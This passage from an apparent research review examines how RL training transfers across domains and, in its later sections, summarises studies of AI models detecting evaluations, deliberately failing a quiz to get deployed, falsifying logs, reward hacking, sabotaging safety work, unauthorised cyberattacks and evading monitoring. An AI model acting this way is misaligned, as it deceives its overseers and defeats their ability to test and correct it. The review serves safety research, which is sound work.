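- **Goal formation** means choosing the right immediate target. When a task asked how often clicks led to store views, the original model divided clicks by views, got rates above 100%, noted that this was strange and carried on. The trained model divided views by clicks.
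- **State construction** means gathering the relevant information and keeping track of it. The original model discarded spreadsheet cells because they contained formulas rather than numbers. The trained model reopened the file to read the calculated values, which the report needed.
- **Goal stability** means holding on to the larger requirement while dealing with a smaller problem. In one software task, the original model wrote a correct parser, then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. In a scheduling task, it identified a course as ineligible and later added it anyway to fix an overloaded semester.
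- **Verification** means checking the thing that matters. After a change to a web component, the original model confirmed that the new functions existed but not whether other code still used the old ones. The trained model searched for those uses and updated them.

These behaviours are close to what Carlsmith calls agentic planning. If they transferred from office work to software, part of the agent's ability to plan transferred too, though any goals of its own did not necessarily transfer.

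The examples are weak evidence that the behaviours caused the gain. Ritchie and colleagues looked only at tasks where the original model had failed and the trained one had passed, and in such pairs the trained model will almost always seem to have planned better. A fairer check would include the tasks that only the original model passed. The researchers also derived the four categories from the cases they examined. They call their causal account a hypothesis and acknowledge that greater persistence or better instruction-following might explain part of the gain.

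Measurements over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks avoid this selection problem:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Attempts that edited further after a passing test | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Retrieved text that the agent had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Lines of code added, on average | 415.5 | 111.7 |

The office tasks didn't involve software tests, so the increase in testing suggests that the model learned a general habit of checking its work. The drop in added lines is harder to interpret, because a few attempts that left large generated files behind could have raised the original average a lot.

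### How reliable is the 5.8-point gain?

Ritchie and colleagues trained the model once and report no error bars. Their scores correspond to 150 and 192 solved tasks out of 731. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4 to 10.1 percentage points for the gain, so chance in the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain it. The interval doesn't cover variation from training the model again. The gain on office tasks, from four solved to 11, is less certain because that test had only 40 tasks.

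The paper analyses 12 held-out office tasks that only the trained model passed, but that model's score of 27.5% amounts to 11 passes in total. At least some of the analysed attempts must therefore come from different runs than the reported scores.

In a July 2026 audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks to be broken. If the broken tasks reject correct work, they lower both models' scores and can't create a gain, so the improvement on the remaining tasks would be about 8 points instead of 5.8. But if a task's tests require details missing from its description, a model might pass by following the repository's conventions more closely, or by luck. A gain on such tasks wouldn't show that the model had become much better at solving the stated problem. Rerunning the comparison on only the sound tasks would show which of these explanations is closer to the truth.

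### Coding tasks and related coding tests

A later Surge AI study used reinforcement learning without an imitation stage, but it tested transfer between more similar tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks and tested it on six programming benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
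|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, but the combined result is fairly strong. The average gain across the benchmarks is 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and its revision only once. The gain also holds for benchmarks that appeared after Surge collected the training tasks.

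These results show transfer between related tests, not between kinds of work. The training tasks deliberately resemble two established formats, changing a repository and completing a job at a command line, and most of the benchmarks use one of them. SWE-Marathon is the least similar because its tasks involve building complete systems over several hours, and the model attempted them through Claude Code, not the agent control program used in training. The number of tasks solved rose from one to five, which is encouraging but too small to say much about projects of that length.

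The coding study gives a plausible reason why better habits could matter so much in a capable model. Mehta and colleagues examined 83 DeepSWE tasks that the original model failed. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the failures broke none of the existing behaviour that the tests checked. In one case, the model built nearly all of a feature with 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, and so failed 16 of 137 tests. A model that fails this way can already write most of the program, and it may pass if it checks the specification again before finishing.

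Mehta and colleagues designed the reward to encourage that kind of care. An attempt that satisfied three of 12 requested checks scored 0.25, but one that broke any protected behaviour scored zero, even if it satisfied all 12. Partial credit also let the model learn from groups in which every attempt failed. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task, all eight attempts in a group fail about 43% of the time.

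Transfer is harder to detect when a developer trains on many kinds of work in turn. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model trained in eight stages. The stage for general tool use raised its score on MCP-Atlas, a test of using tools, by 7.8 points and its score on simulated retail customer service by 9.8. But that stage targeted those skills, and the stage-by-stage results don't include software scores from just before it, so they can't show whether it also improved software work. After further stages for coding, search and open-ended answers, the tool-use score rose another 2.5 points and the customer-service score another 1.5, so the later stages may have helped a little with both skills.

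### Why did the large model transfer more?

In the office study, the gain on SWE-Bench Pro was about a third of the gain on office tasks. For Xi and colleagues' agents, the ratio was about a twelfth, and most of Liu and colleagues' agents got worse at the other work. The ratio of a third is imprecise because the test of office tasks was small, but the contrast is large enough to need an explanation.

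Model size is one possible explanation. A large model probably has more knowledge of software that it could use with better habits, as the near-misses on DeepSWE suggest. An 8-billion-parameter model that rarely solves a Sokoban puzzle may not have enough knowledge for better habits to help. But the only direct comparison of sizes here is between models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, both far smaller than the 122-billion-parameter model, and their held-out gains were the same.

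The variety of training tasks may matter too. The office collection covered 27 categories of task and many tools, so a trick that worked with only one tool would have earned little reward overall. Each of the small agents trained in a single environment, where such a trick could earn reward on every task. Xi and colleagues found that adding a second environment helped hardly at all, which is weak evidence against this explanation, though two environments are much less varied than 27 categories.

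The effect of imitation is harder to assess. The office demonstrations didn't harm the Qwen model's programming, although the demonstrations at Meta made skills they didn't cover easier to lose. One possible reason is that Kimi K2.6's examples also taught useful habits. Another is that the Surge researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much the model forgot.

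The best-supported explanation across these studies is that office work and software repair require many of the same steps. In both, an agent searches through files, works out which information matters, makes a change and checks the result. Training on search questions helped with shopping for much the same reason, and the negotiation results also support this explanation. If so, the office result is consistent with the small-model results, because office work and software repair are more alike than their subjects suggest. No study here tests this directly. One test would be to give the office-trained model a task that shares few of those steps, such as Sokoban, and see whether the gain disappears.

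If transfer depends on the steps that tasks share, a developer can't judge an agent's likely skills from the subject of its training. An agent trained only on spreadsheets and calendars might still become noticeably better at modifying software.

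## Why does training in one domain change behaviour in others?

Most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes a language model use its existing abilities more often and in more contexts. Researchers call this explanation elicitation. The main alternative is that the model learns new skills in training and applies them to other subjects. Some experiments seem to show new skills, but nearly always within the kind of task the model trained on.

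Neither explanation accounts for why a change in how a language model handles maths problems should carry over when someone asks it for an email. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who trained Qwen and Gemma on the same maths problems, explain this with a mathematical model, though it needs strong assumptions. It also explains how the same training could help with one task and hurt another.

### Can the base model already solve the problems?

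If reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has, the base model should eventually solve anything the trained model can, given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 using Pass@N. According to Zhai and colleagues' summary, the trained models did better with a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up when both had many. The ProRL paper counters that training for much longer does let a model solve more problems.

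Cheng, Huang and colleagues drew 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base, before and after maths training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Before, 1 attempt | After, 1 attempt | Before, 1,024 attempts | After, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
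| CodeContests | 19.7 | 25.8 | 63.1 | 63.7 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

On the maths and coding tests, training raised scores a lot when the model had one attempt at each problem and hardly at all when it had 1,024, as expected if training works by elicitation. At 1,024 attempts, the AIME 2024 score fell and the other AIME score rose, but each changed by only two problems out of 30. Of the two AIME 2024 problems that the model no longer solved after training, the base model had solved one three times and the other once. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would get a given answer right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. One or three successes are therefore poor evidence that a model can solve a problem. Wen and colleagues reportedly found that the comparison can change when the reasoning is graded as well as the final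 answer.

BoxNet is a planning puzzle in which the model has to move coloured boxes to their targets. A lucky guess is much less likely here because the answer is a whole plan. Gemma's result is even clearer than Qwen's. After maths training, Gemma solved all 16 puzzles it had solved before and 14 new ones. If training had made no difference, gaining 14 puzzles and losing none would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tries. However, Gemma's success rate on a single attempt fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, because it became less reliable on the puzzles it could already solve.

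One puzzle accounts for about three quarters of Gemma's successes on the new puzzles. The model had to deliver a red, a blue and a green box, and take the blue box to an adjacent square first. The original model failed all 1,024 times, and the maths-trained model succeeded 749 times. In one pair of answers the researchers compared, both plans were in the correct format, but the original model's delivered only the red box, while the trained model's delivered all three.

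This apparent new ability might only be an increase from one very small chance of success to another. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row probably has a chance of success below about 0.3% per attempt, but not necessarily zero. A model with a 0.01% chance per attempt would solve a puzzle within 1,024 attempts about 10% of the time, and one with a 0.2% chance would do so about 87% of the time.

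Cheng, Huang and colleagues also had a language model sort Qwen's answers to 240 questions by solution method. Across up to 16 answers per question, the average number of different methods fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one coding problem, eight of the base model's answers used an efficient search through a sorted list, while all 16 of the trained model's answers did. We would expect these results if training elicits methods the base model already has.

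However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These methods weren't necessarily new, since a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

### How little has to change inside the model

Interpretability researchers have studied what reasoning training changes inside a model. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the hidden state at a given layer. Researchers can train steering vectors by reinforcement learning without changing the model's original weights.

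In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers in total. Training them raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as training all the weights. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the vectors raised accuracy from 29.3% to 79.9%, while full training raised it to 86.5%. The other two models started at about 1%, so much of their improvement probably came from learning to put the answer where the grader checked.

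The researchers conclude that the base models already had the reasoning skills. Their working assumption, as they call it, is that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. This seems reasonable for such a simple change, but the experiment doesn't test it.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train even fewer parameters, just 13 in a Qwen2.5 model, and it reached 91% on GSM8K. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, which can hold very little mathematics, so nearly all of the knowledge must have come from the base model. On harder tests, including AIME, training 1,000 times fewer parameters still recovered 90% of the improvement.

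Some of what training adds is very simple. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single steering vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector closed more than half of the gap between the base model and the fully trained model on six maths tests, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Putting "To" at the start of the base model's answers raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's effect. Presumably an answer that begins with "To" tends to continue along the lines of "To solve this problem, we first...", and the model then works through the steps.

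Elicitation may generally be harder than that result suggests, because Qwen2.5-Math is also the family that improved with random rewards. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector mainly promoted the word "Step" and closed only a modest part of the gap. Vectors in earlier layers affected more than the opening word. For example, the vector just before Qwen's last layer promoted words about process, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution".

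Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained in the Qwen2.5-7B base model gave the instruction-tuned version 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 74%. This probably works because the two versions share the relevant features from pretraining. But vectors from the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse.

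*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) offers a slightly different account. It describes the trained model as having learned sophisticated rules for using mechanisms that the base model already had. It tries to rebuild a reasoning model by letting the base model write the answer and using what the trained model learned to decide when to activate particular kinds of reasoning. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a parallel result in image generation, where training only steering vectors produced larger gains than those of two models tuned by reinforcement learning.

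These experiments suggest a simple reason for transfer. A steering vector is the same whatever the prompt is about, so if training on maths amounts to adding something close to a fixed vector, the model also adds it when writing an email. The effect can still differ between subjects, because a small push towards "To" matters only where "To" was already a plausible next word.

However, both steering studies of language models tested their vectors only on maths. They show that a small change can produce most of the gain, but this doesn't prove that ordinary training works by making the same change.

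### Can training teach new combinations of skills?

A model could learn something new by combining skills it already has. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the model already knows how to add and multiply but may not know how to find the right sequence of operations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained a model on this puzzle and recorded the structure of each solution. For example, (3 + 5) × (10 − 2) is balanced because each half is a smaller problem, while 3 + (5 × (10 − 2)) is nested, with each further operation on the right-hand side of the one before it.

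The trained model could handle more numbers than in training and use structures it had never seen. It learned shallow, balanced structures first and remained unreliable on right-heavy ones. This is good evidence that the model reused parts of its solutions, but all of it comes from one puzzle.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a bigger effect in programming. The model learned to write simulations with features such as rotating boxes, moving boxes, and gravity. Its success rate on combinations of features it hadn't practised rose from near zero to 60–70%. But success stayed near zero when the simulation needed a different kind of solution, such as finding special repeating paths.

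Results in maths are weaker. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on two separate maths skills at a time, then tested them on problems that needed both. The models got better at each skill but showed only a limited ability to combine them. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that the programs were easier to combine because one can merge two pieces of code, whereas a maths problem may require a new idea about how two methods fit together.

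A missing skill can also limit transfer. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models on basic skills using one-dimensional data, then tested them on building structures from two-dimensional points. One task required splitting the points along a chosen dimension, which the models hadn't practised. The earlier training helped only a little on this task, and training on it directly helped much more.

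*Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs solved 69.4% of chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. If the model has the same chance of solving each part and must solve all three, those scores correspond to 89% and 74% per part. Better reliability on each part could therefore explain the whole gain, without any new skill in putting the parts together.

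So reinforcement learning can probably teach some new combinations, at least in code and number puzzles. None of these experiments shows a model learning a combination in one subject and using it in another, which the new-skill explanation of transfer requires. The BoxNet result comes closest because practising maths helped Gemma with a planning puzzle, but it doesn't show what Gemma learned from maths that helped.

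### A model of how a strategy spreads

In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' mathematical model, a language model produces every answer by picking a strategy, such as "plan and check", and then carrying it out. The strategies come from a fixed list shared by all subjects. The paper's Theorem 4.1 describes how training on some prompts changes the choice of strategy for another prompt.

1. The model represents each prompt x by a fixed list of numbers φ(x), its features. Each strategy z has its own list of trainable weights θ(z). The strategy's score on a prompt is the dot product θ(z) · φ(x), which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results.
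2. The probability of a strategy is proportional to e raised to its score. A higher score therefore makes a strategy more likely, and adding a constant to the score multiplies the strategy's odds by a constant.
3. Training on a prompt xᵢ can change θ(z) only by adding or subtracting multiples of φ(xᵢ), since those features are all that connects the weights to the score.
4. On a new prompt x′, each such change matters in proportion to how much the features of the two prompts overlap. The overlap is cᵢ = φ(x′) · φ(xᵢ) / |φ(xᵢ)|². If training raises a strategy's score by 4 on the maths prompt and the overlap is 0.5, the score rises by 2 on the new prompt.
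5. The total change in score on the new prompt is the sum of these contributions. Since scores are logarithms, adding scores means multiplying probabilities.

This gives the theorem's formula:

new P(z | x′) ∝ old P(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [new P(z | xᵢ) / old P(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ

Here ∏ multiplies the terms for all the training prompts, and ∝ means the results still need rescaling so that the probabilities of all strategies add up to 1.

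Suppose there are only two strategies, "plan and check" and "answer directly", and treat maths as a single prompt. Training raises the probability of "plan and check" on maths from 20% to 90%. This multiplies the odds by 36, from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.9/0.1 = 9. On an unrelated prompt, "plan and check" starts at 10%, or odds of 1/9. The formula multiplies these odds by 36 raised to the power of the overlap.

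| Overlap with maths | Odds multiplied by | Plan and check | Answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/6 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 36 | 80% | 20% |

With an overlap of 0.5, for example, the new odds are 6 × 1/9 = 2/3, a probability of 40%. If the new task is to fix a program and only "plan and check" works, the model's success rate rises from 10% to 40%, assuming it carries out the strategy correctly, even though the training involved no software.

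The same numbers produce forgetting if the new task needs the other strategy. Suppose the task is to make a single tool call and stop, so that only "answer directly" works. The success rate then falls from 90% to 60%, or to 20% if the overlap is complete. The maths-trained Qwen failed in roughly this way in its answer about axolotls, when it made the right call and then kept going. In the model, greater overlap spreads the habit further, which can help or hurt depending on the new task.

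Small overlaps can add up. If training changes them all equally, a hundred maths prompts with overlaps of 0.005 together have the same effect as one prompt with an overlap of 0.5. Longer training also spreads the strategy further. If maths training continued until "plan and check" reached 99.9%, its probability on the new prompt with an overlap of 0.5 would be about 88% instead of 40%. In the theorem's limiting case, where training runs to completion with a vanishingly small KL penalty, any positive overlap would raise that probability to 100% in this example.

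### How much does the theorem explain?

The derivation assumes that features stay fixed during training, but training a real model's weights changes how it represents prompts. It also assumes that the features of different training prompts don't overlap. Those of two maths problems surely do in practice, though Cheng, Huang and colleagues say the analysis extends to features that are merely linearly independent. The derivation also requires very small updates, and the full theorem requires features that separate right answers from wrong ones.

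The theorem shows that even a large rise in Pass@N doesn't require a new strategy. If a useful strategy starts out very rare, making it more common can let the model often solve a puzzle that it almost never solved before. Pass@N can also fall if training makes a needed strategy rarer. The theorem can't settle the dispute about new skills, because it assumes that every strategy is already available.

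The theorem's biggest practical weakness is the overlap. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compare the theorem with their results only qualitatively, so one can always explain a gain by a positive overlap and a helpful strategy, or a loss by an unhelpful strategy. The theorem would be much more convincing if someone estimated the overlap from the base model and used it to predict which scores would rise. For now, it offers a plausible mechanism that makes the elicitation explanation precise.

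### Why on-policy training disturbs other skills less

The model also helps explain why imitation can do more damage than reinforcement learning. Suppose a base model uses method A 60% of the time, method B 30% and method C 10%, and both A and B solve the training problems. In the theorem's limiting case, reinforcement learning removes C and keeps A and B in their original two-to-one ratio. Supervised fine-tuning on an expert who always uses B removes A as well. If another subject needs A, and its features overlap with those of the training problems, the fine-tuned model will do badly there.

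A similar difference appears in individual words. Suppose an expert's answer contains a word that the model gives a probability of 0.1%. Imitation pushes that word's score up almost as hard as possible each time it appears. In on-policy training, the model writes the word only about once in a thousand attempts, so the average push is about a thousandth as large, even if the word always earns a reward. On-policy training therefore mostly strengthens some of the model's existing behaviours over others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies on-policy data as a major reason why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

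KL divergence, the quantity behind the KL penalty, measures how much training has changed a model's word choices. At each point in a text, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the trained model's probability and q is the base model's. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, raising a token's probability from 10% to 20% gives a divergence of about 0.04, and raising it from 0.1% to 50% gives about 2.8.

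Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty, led to much lower KL divergence from the original model than supervised fine-tuning did, on both reasoning and other tasks. On maths problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed how the model used logical words such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning changed many kinds of words, including some unrelated to the task.

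They also measured representation drift, which is how far training moves the model's hidden states. For each kind of task, they reduced the hidden states to two main dimensions, averaged them across layers, and measured the distance between the averages before and after training.

| Training on maths | Drift on maths | Drift on other reasoning | Drift on non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
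| SFT (thinking) | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT (non-thinking) | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

Reinforcement learning caused the least drift in every column. But on non-reasoning tasks, it caused almost as much as SFT on thinking solutions, even though the reinforcement learning model's scores on those tasks rose and the SFT model's collapsed. So drift alone is a poor guide to damage. Measuring drift in two dimensions can miss a lot, and a large shift might be harmless if it doesn't change the model's answers. SFT's higher learning rate could also account for some of the differences.

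Imitation also made a larger change than reinforcement learning in other experiments. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues counted the different sequences of searches their agents tried in 64 attempts at each question. The original model averaged 40.1 and the one trained by reinforcement learning averaged 45.5, but the one trained to imitate expert searches averaged 14.7.

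A smaller change can still affect other subjects. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, where a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores each token. When the two models came from the same base model, training on maths prompts alone brought the student close to the teacher's level at coding. Maths problems that the teacher never solved were as useful for training as ones it always solved, so the student was apparently learning the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers.

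The student also picked up the teacher's weaknesses. One teacher was good at maths but worse than the student at science. When it scored the student's answers to maths prompts, the training lowered the student's science score. When the teacher came from a different base model, its influence was much more limited to the subject of the prompts.

A possible reason is that two models with the same origin differ mainly by a small change that affects all subjects, much like a steering vector. Matching the teacher on maths would then reproduce most of that change in every subject. Li and colleagues conclude that when developers combine several expert teachers, sending maths prompts to the maths expert and coding prompts to the coding expert doesn't keep each expert's influence within its own subject, and that strengthening one expert's influence can weaken what the student learned from another.

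### What each explanation predicts about confinement

If the elicitation account is right, training in one domain won't produce narrow competence, because the model's competence was already broad before that training. A model that learned about computer security from its pretraining text still has that knowledge after training on spreadsheets, and the training might make it better at using what it knows. It also doesn't take much to bring out an ability, if one word or 13 numbers can do it. On this account, though, training on office work shouldn't make a model good at hacking if the base model had no relevant ability, so developers could learn a lot about the risk by testing the base model thoroughly.

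If the new-skill explanation is right, competence should be easier to confine to the training domain, because new combinations of skills seem to work mainly on tasks that resemble the training and use the same component skills. But the trained model could then do things that the base model couldn't, and tests of the base model wouldn't reveal them.

The strategy-selection model is most relevant to narrow planning because it describes when a model uses a strategy rather than whether it could. It predicts that planning will spread to any prompt whose features overlap positively with those of the training prompts, and will spread further as training continues. Subject matter only roughly indicates this overlap. Requests to reorganize a calendar and to repair a program might share features that make planning useful, such as many requirements and a checkable result. That would fit the increase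 in testing that Surge AI saw when its model trained on office tasks worked on software.

Planning would stay within the training domain only where the overlap is zero or negative, and no developer has shown how to ensure that for everything a deployed agent might read. In this model, however, "plan and check" is only a way of answering a prompt, not a goal the system itself has.

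## Do strategic awareness and unwanted habits spread as well?

A language model gets most of the knowledge it needs for strategic awareness from pretraining, so this awareness doesn't have to spread from the training domain. Habits of conduct sometimes spread, whether good or bad. Nearly all the evidence comes from general-purpose models, and in several experiments the training covered many domains at once.

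Strategic awareness and unwanted habits both matter because a model that learned to plan and check its work on spreadsheets is a threat only if it also understands how power would help it and is inclined to act on that understanding.

### What a model knows before the training starts

Unlike AlphaGo, a language model learns from text about people and institutions. Knowing what managers can order, what money buys and what happens when someone revokes a password helps it predict the next word of a contract or a news report. The text also includes discussions of misaligned AI and stories in which people lose control of AI, as OpenAI's *How Far Does Alignment Midtraining Generalize?* (2026) points out.

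Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that training on large amounts of internet text seems ill-suited to limiting a system's understanding of its strategic situation. He also warned that a system might infer strategically important facts from harmless-looking information, so removing the obvious documents might not be enough. Later training on maths doesn't reward the model for forgetting what it learned about its situation. But strategic awareness also requires a system to use such knowledge in its plans, which pretraining alone doesn't guarantee.

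Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for one piece of this knowledge, the difference between being tested and being used. They gave six open-weight models 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the paired hidden states to find a direction in each model, then scored new prompts by how far their hidden states lay along it. At each model's best layer, a random message from a real user scored higher than a random benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Real messages and benchmark questions also differ in subject and style, so the direction may partly track those differences.

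Two of the models belong to the Olmo 3 family, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. The base versions already separated the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning improved the separation, but the later stages, which end with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, hardly changed the direction. The cosine similarity between the directions at these stages was at least 0.998, where 1 means identical.

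The models rarely mentioned being tested. For the larger Olmo model, the share of answers with any sign of this awareness rose from 0.9% in the base version to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% at the end of training. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.5% to 3.7% and then fell to 3.2%. How strongly a model internally represented a prompt as a test barely predicted whether it would mention one, so a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't detected one.

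### Recognising a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported a much larger increase in how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 said it was probably being tested for alignment. On alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, o3 said this in 2% of answers before a reinforcement learning run and 20.6% after it. The run came before any safety training, was meant only to improve the model's capabilities, and included no alignment scenarios.

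Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined this run in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the story in the prompt. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. Metagaming became more common on both alignment and capability tests, but a narrower form, suspecting that it is in an alignment test, stayed at zero on capability tests. In one scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

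Another scenario suggests that the incentives in a prompt matter. The model takes a quiz and is told that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. As training progressed, the model mentioned being evaluated more often. This increase did not occur when the researchers reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment, although both versions told the model that it was in an evaluation.

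Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming is useful for earning reward in general, since a model that correctly guesses what a grader will check can score better in almost any environment. If they are right, we would expect the habit to transfer. But o3's training covered many environments, and nobody has shown that training on maths alone would produce the same increase. The 20.6% figure also covers only what the model wrote down, so part of the rise could come from the model mentioning suspicions it had previously left out of its written reasoning.

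Recognising a test requires much less than strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. A model can suspect a hidden grader without knowing what it could do with more computing power. The quiz scenario comes closer to testing strategic awareness, because a model that answers badly to get deployed is choosing its actions based on a view of its own position. The researchers report that the finished o3's misbehaviour there seemed at least partly motivated by such consequences. But the scenario stated those consequences, which a test of strategic awareness would leave the model to work out.

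More awareness didn't simply lead to worse behaviour. In a scenario where the model could lie to a safety board about its answers to a survey, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during the capabilities run but ended close to where it began. What happened between that run and deployment, when o3 also received alignment training, varied a lot:

| Scenario | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, after | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, after |
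|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately failing a quiz | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the second row means the model learned to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

### Cheating learned in coding environments

Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits a flaw in its grader to earn reward without doing the task, for example by changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four games with built-in loopholes, including one where the model could tamper with its reward and one where it evaluated itself. Models trained in these games often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

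Learning to cheat on code is a bigger problem if the model then misbehaves in unrelated settings as well. This spread from one narrow kind of misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment, and researchers first found it in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code.

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reward hacking can have the same effect. They first trained a pretrained model on documents about reward hacks, then gave it reinforcement learning on hackable coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. The timing suggests that the model changed in some general way as it learned to cheat.

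A version of inoculation prompting also reduced the spread. With this method, developers tell the model during training to do the unwanted thing, and it then does it less when nobody asks. A plausible reason is that a model that cheats after being told to is following instructions, so the reward strengthens obedience along with cheating. If the model cheats without being told to, it is rewarded for ignoring what its developers wanted, and that tendency could affect its behaviour in any situation.

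The documents in the first step may also matter. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that discuss an AI's tendency to cheat, without demonstrating it, could make the model cheat more or less often. They describe this work, also from Anthropic, as preliminary. If the result holds up, a model's behavior in a flawed coding environment depends partly on training documents about AI systems in such environments.

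Other groups have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's production environments, and they released their code so that others can check the result. By contrast, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports scores of 0% on the main test of misalignment for both a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that hacked its rewards and a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of hacking. The researchers still concluded that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviours. In GPT-4o, the fine-tuning also increased the activity of an internal feature associated with toxic characters, so there may have been a small shift that the main test missed.

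The o3 run fits the view that reward hacking causes broad misbehaviour. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout the run, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no misaligned answers when they ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study on the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased metagaming without producing the broad misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues saw.

*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* describes a larger version of the experiment that Anthropic ran in 2026. The researchers trained a model about the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's largest, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode.

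The model took actions far outside its task even though its apparent objective, reward in the current episode, was extremely short-term. This suggests that short, bounded tasks don't reliably keep a system's planning modest. The sabotage in the 2025 study did not reappear, which shows that a model can acquire one kind of dangerous behaviour without acquiring all of them.

### Do models become more likely to seek power?

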